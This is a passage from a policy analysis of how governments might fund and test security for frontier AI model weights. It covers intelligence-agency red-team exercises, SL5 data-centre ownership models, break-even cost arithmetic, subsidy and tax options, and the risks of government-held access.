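Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, with the developers' knowledge. These "live-fire" exercises would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception of staff, and some would start with an employee's login to test the defenses against insiders. Developers would have to fix the serious problems quickly. Commercial testers can't copy a state agency's methods. Thiergart also asked the intelligence community to test developers' defenses.

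RAND's attacker budgets give a rough idea of the cost. Quarterly tests of five developers make 20 exercises a year:

20 × $10 million (an OC4 operation) = $200 million a year

20 × $1 billion (an OC5 operation) = $20 billion a year

The second figure is out of reach, so agencies could test only parts of a top-priority attack. A real OC4 operation also takes about a year, which is too long for a quarterly exercise. Starting with a stolen or borrowed login would shorten the exercise by skipping the months an attacker would spend getting in. The CIA's part would need careful legal work, since Congress barred the agency from internal security functions in 1947.

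Intelligence about planned attacks costs even less. Nevo proposes regular and emergency reports on threats to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems. He also wants agencies to use existing small-business research grants to move anti-tamper methods into commercial chips, and he proposes public testbeds where specialists try to break AI hardware. Under his plan, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would expand a program that translates old software into a safer programming language.

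### Who would pay, own and run the sites

| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo's pilot sites | Defense or Energy Department funds, directs or builds them | Not settled | Not settled |
| Nevo's full-scale SL5 sites | Government and companies together | Government | A public-private partnership |
| IFP's Special Compute Zones | Companies, with federal help to finance power plants | Companies | Companies |
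| Thiergart's incentives | Companies, in return for cheaper power or building exemptions, with some public funding | Companies | Companies |

Ladish also argued for a public-private partnership, without this much detail.

Under Nevo's three-step plan, the Defense and Energy Departments and CAISI, the US center for AI standards, would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible. The study would include writing the construction requirements and settling the legal authority. Either the Defense or the Energy Department would then build the small inference-only pilot sites to test components, train staff and host sensitive government work. These sites could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it needed far better protection. Full-scale sites would come last, at a cost Nevo estimates in the tens of billions of dollars.

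He compares the full-scale sites to the Energy Department's national laboratories. The department owns 17 of them, and contractors run all but one. At Los Alamos, the contractor is a company formed by two universities and the research organization Battelle. The government sets the mission and pays for the work. The contractor manages it and hires the scientists, so a laboratory can offer salaries and careers outside the civil service.

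This arrangement would suit an AI site less well. If OpenAI operated the building, Google would be unlikely to bring its best weights there. A neutral contractor would solve that problem, but every developer's researchers would then have to compete for chips and follow somebody else's schedule. The laboratories also do mostly government work, whereas a developer wants to train models to sell. Nevo leaves the terms of the partnership to the feasibility study's work on operational models.

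IFP proposes Special Compute Zones, where the sites would remain privately owned. The government would help companies build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts by speeding up permits and financing new power plants, and the companies would promise strong security in return. IFP suggests building on federal land, at old coal plants and at existing nuclear sites. The government would also appoint one official to coordinate the agencies, exempt some projects from environmental review, and address parts shortages with the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defense.

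This trade could be attractive, because speed is worth a lot to a data center owner. The one-gigawatt site described earlier has 504,000 chips. Assume that they rent for $3 an hour and that the owner keeps a third after all expenses:

504,000 × 730 hours × $3 ÷ 3 ≈ $370 million a month

Opening a site a year earlier would earn about $4.4 billion, close to the estimated $4.5 billion premium for full shielding. A discount of $10 per megawatt-hour on electricity would save only $88 million a year, about a tenth of the premium after five years. IFP likewise puts the cost of a chip's electricity at only about 5 percent of the chip's yearly capital cost. Of Thiergart's two examples, the building exemptions would therefore probably persuade developers more than the cheap power.

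Under both offers, the company needs the permit before it builds, but nobody can inspect its security until the building is finished. A government that had already connected a 5-gigawatt campus would be reluctant to switch it off over a missing shield. Officials could instead ask for a deposit and return it when inspectors confirm the security level. Permits also can't remove every delay. According to IFP, the largest maker of gas turbines was reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and a new transmission line takes ten years on average.

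### What governments had done by late 2026

The US government has given AI data centers land and faster approvals but has asked for little weight security in exchange. President Biden's order of January 2025 opened federal sites to AI developers and added some security requirements, which IFP considered too weak to stop state attackers. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025. His new order on permitting covers projects that commit at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand, among others, and lets the Commerce Department support them with loans, grants and tax incentives without requiring them to reach a security level. The same month, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, both built for the nuclear weapons program.

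*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in the same week, directs the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST to work with industry to write technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centers. It also tells agencies to work with private developers on protection against hackers and insiders. It assigns no money to either task.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. This gives companies that want military contracts a reason to improve security, but the act doesn't pay for the improvements. The 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models and the scientific data behind them, but it didn't set up a program to build SL5 sites.

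Nevo's program would be large compared with federal AI spending. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts non-defense federal research on AI at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year. A $30 billion program spread over three years would cost $10 billion a year, about three times the actual 2025 figure, though the defense budget could cover part of it.

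Other governments have mostly paid for computing capacity or written security rules. The UK's AI Growth Zones offer faster planning decisions and grid connections, as IFP's zones would, but don't require stronger security in return. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would put larger data centers under a security regulator, at the owners' expense. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five very large AI computing sites, which public and private investors would finance together. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to secure them but offers no grants for doing so.

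### When would a research program pay off?

In March 2026 RAND examined whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified. The study tests this under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary posted that month on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026). It uses break-even analysis, a method for decisions where nobody knows the odds. An ordinary cost-benefit study needs an estimate of how much harm the program will prevent. Break-even analysis instead calculates how much harm the program would have to prevent to justify its price, and readers can judge whether that much is believable. An earlier study, summarized on RAND's page about the September 11 attacks, applies the same logic to preventing and responding to AI disasters.

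The arithmetic is a single division:

required cut in risk = cost ÷ (chance of disaster × size of loss)

The table applies it to a $10 billion program and a disaster that might happen over ten years. (The cost, chances and losses are invented and aren't RAND's.)

| Loss from the disaster | Chance of 1% in ten years | Chance of 10% in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Can't break even | 100% |
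| $1 trillion | 100% | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 1% |

If a $1 trillion disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, the program has to cut that chance to 9 percent to justify its cost. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, a cut to 9.9 percent is enough. Losses on that scale do occur. Two Harvard economists estimated in 2020 that the coronavirus pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lost lives as well as lost output.

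A skeptic who thinks a disaster very unlikely will find the program wasteful, and no break-even table can change that. It is also easy to assume an enormous loss, and then almost any program appears to pay off, including a useless one that someone claims will lower the risk by a hundredth. A change of a tenth of a percentage point is too small to measure afterwards.

Protecting weights may only delay the harm. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain dangerous AI permanently. If a disaster is equally likely in each of the ten years, but other developers release equally dangerous models after two, secure storage can prevent only the first two years' harm, a fifth of the total. In the $1 trillion case with a 10 percent chance, the program must then prevent half of those two years' harm, instead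 of a tenth of the ten-year total. The program would prevent more harm if the same secure buildings protected each new generation of models.

### Money for companies that are already rich

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned more than $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, so subsidizing their security looks like a gift to shareholders. Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, note that some people involved in AI development think the private sector may well fund future AI training by itself. If it can pay for training, it can probably also pay a 9 percent security premium.

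A government could ask for equity in return for its help. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in return for grants, most of which the company had already won. A similar deal with an AI developer would give the public a share of its profits, but would also give the government a reason to regulate it leniently. The industry could also pay as a group, for example through a tax on AI chips, which the economist Charles Jones suggested as a way to fund safety research (Stanford GSB, 2026). If half of the four companies' capital spending goes to chips, a tax of 2.7 percent would raise $10 billion a year. Developers with the most computing power, who are also the most attractive targets, would pay the most.

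Public money can also replace private money. In the model of defense spending above, the developer spends 1 unit when society would want 3. If the government pays a share *s* of every unit, the developer chooses:

√(4 ÷ (1 − s)) − 1

Total spending reaches 3 units when the government's share, *s*, is 75 percent, the same as the share of the harm that falls on outsiders. The government then pays 2.25 units and the company pays 0.75, a quarter less than it would have spent on its own. Taxpayers get 2 extra units for 2.25, which is a reasonable price. But a developer that expects such a grant in two years has a good reason to postpone the 1 unit it would have bought today.

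ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that federal grants for medical research raised the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But any company can use much of that research, while a shielded hall serves only one. Public money is therefore less likely to displace private money when it pays for a shared tool, such as the tamper-resistant vault for weights that RAND proposed. Without public money, the few likely buyers would have to share the development cost or wait for someone else to pay it.

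### Can governments keep the secret?

The agencies that would test and guard the weights have had security failures of their own. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack soon used one of them to disable computers around the world. The same year, WikiLeaks published CIA hacking tools that an employee had copied. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the kind of laboratory that Nevo takes as a model. The Energy Department said the attack had affected very few systems.

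Defenders of a public program can argue that weights, unlike hacking tools, are too large to get past a cap on outgoing data, and that developers' own security record is no better. But neither argument addresses the risk from Nevo's quarterly test attacks. After a few years, the government would hold a list of ways into every leading AI company, and that list would fit on a single drive. It would be safer if the testers deleted their findings once the developer had fixed the flaws.

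Speed is another weak point of government funding. Congress passed the CHIPS Act, a program of grants for chip factories, in August 2022, and the Commerce Department completed its first multibillion-dollar award 27 months later, in November 2024. A security program that began in January 2027 and moved at the same pace would sign its first big contract in April 2029. That is eleven months after the three-year goal Thiergart announced in May 2025 expires, and eight months before the end of 2029, the latest date in the draft standard. IFP counters with the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program of 2020, and says the first COVID vaccine took nine months, compared with ten years for an average drug. Part of that success came from a July 2020 contract in which the government promised Pfizer nearly $2 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine worked. An agency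 could promise to buy the first working vaults on the same terms, without managing the research.

Government-owned sites would also concentrate power. Whoever controls a site can decide which companies may use it, and the Defense Department's break with Anthropic in 2026 suggests that such decisions won't depend on security alone. The sites would also hide the most capable models from journalists, independent researchers and most of Congress. Leaving ownership with companies reduces this danger, but the models would be just as hidden, under the control of a few executives. A RAND exercise in the *Infinite Potential* series has a US company seek government support in a race with China, and participants often favored capital investment and looser energy rules. In a real crisis, officials might well provide the money before settling the terms.

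### A rule without money

Governments could require the security and let companies pay for it, as they do with fire safety. California and the European Union have taken a first step. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, but each developer chooses its own level of security. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The EU can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide sales, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its current rate. The EU's code of practice asks developers to protect against insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3.

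The next table compares four ways to pay the extra $4.5 billion that shielding one gigawatt costs. The tax credit is set at 35 percent, the rate the United States offers chip factories.

| Instrument | Taxpayers pay | Company pays | Does it stop a rival from skipping security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for the full premium | $4.5 billion | Nothing | No |
| Faster power in return for security | Little | $4.5 billion, mostly recovered by opening a year earlier | Only if the rival wants the power too |
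| Rule with a 35% tax credit | $1.6 billion | $2.9 billion | Yes, within the country |
| Rule without money | Nothing | $4.5 billion | Yes, within the country |

Checking whether companies obey a rule would be cheap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that a basic outside audit of a developer's safety and security would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough kind several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. At $5 million each, auditing five developers would cost $25 million a year.

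On these numbers the unfunded rule looks best, since it removes the advantage of refusing and costs taxpayers almost nothing. But it can't supply intelligence, state-grade testing or anti-tamper technology, and nobody can comply yet because some parts of SL5 don't exist. A law that required SL5 tomorrow would either stop frontier development or, more likely, lead regulators to accept something weaker under the same name. The effectiveness of the available legal measures is also uncertain, according to *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026).

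Jackson reprints several options from a 2006 study of critical infrastructure, two of which would cost the government very little. One is antitrust protection, which would let competitors agree on a security standard without fear of a lawsuit. Developers would need it to adopt SL5 together, since rivals who jointly accept slower research can look like a cartel. The other is to publish companies' weaknesses and let courts hold the companies responsible, which would give them a reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Publishing a developer's unfixed weaknesses would help thieves, so an auditor could release only the developer's security grade.

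A split of the bill follows fairly naturally from all this. Taxpayers would fund what every developer could use or what only an agency can provide, and companies would pay for their own buildings under a rule with one date for all. The public part might include the vault ($500 million, as assumed earlier), a 20-megawatt pilot site at the earlier price per gigawatt with full shielding ($1.1 billion), and three years of OC4-sized tests ($600 million):

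$0.5 billion + $1.1 billion + $0.6 billion = $2.2 billion over three years

That is about $730 million a year, less than a quarter of what the US government spent on non-defense AI research in 2025. Lawmakers could write the rule now and have it take effect a fixed time after the pilot site passes its tests, so that developers know the requirements in advance.
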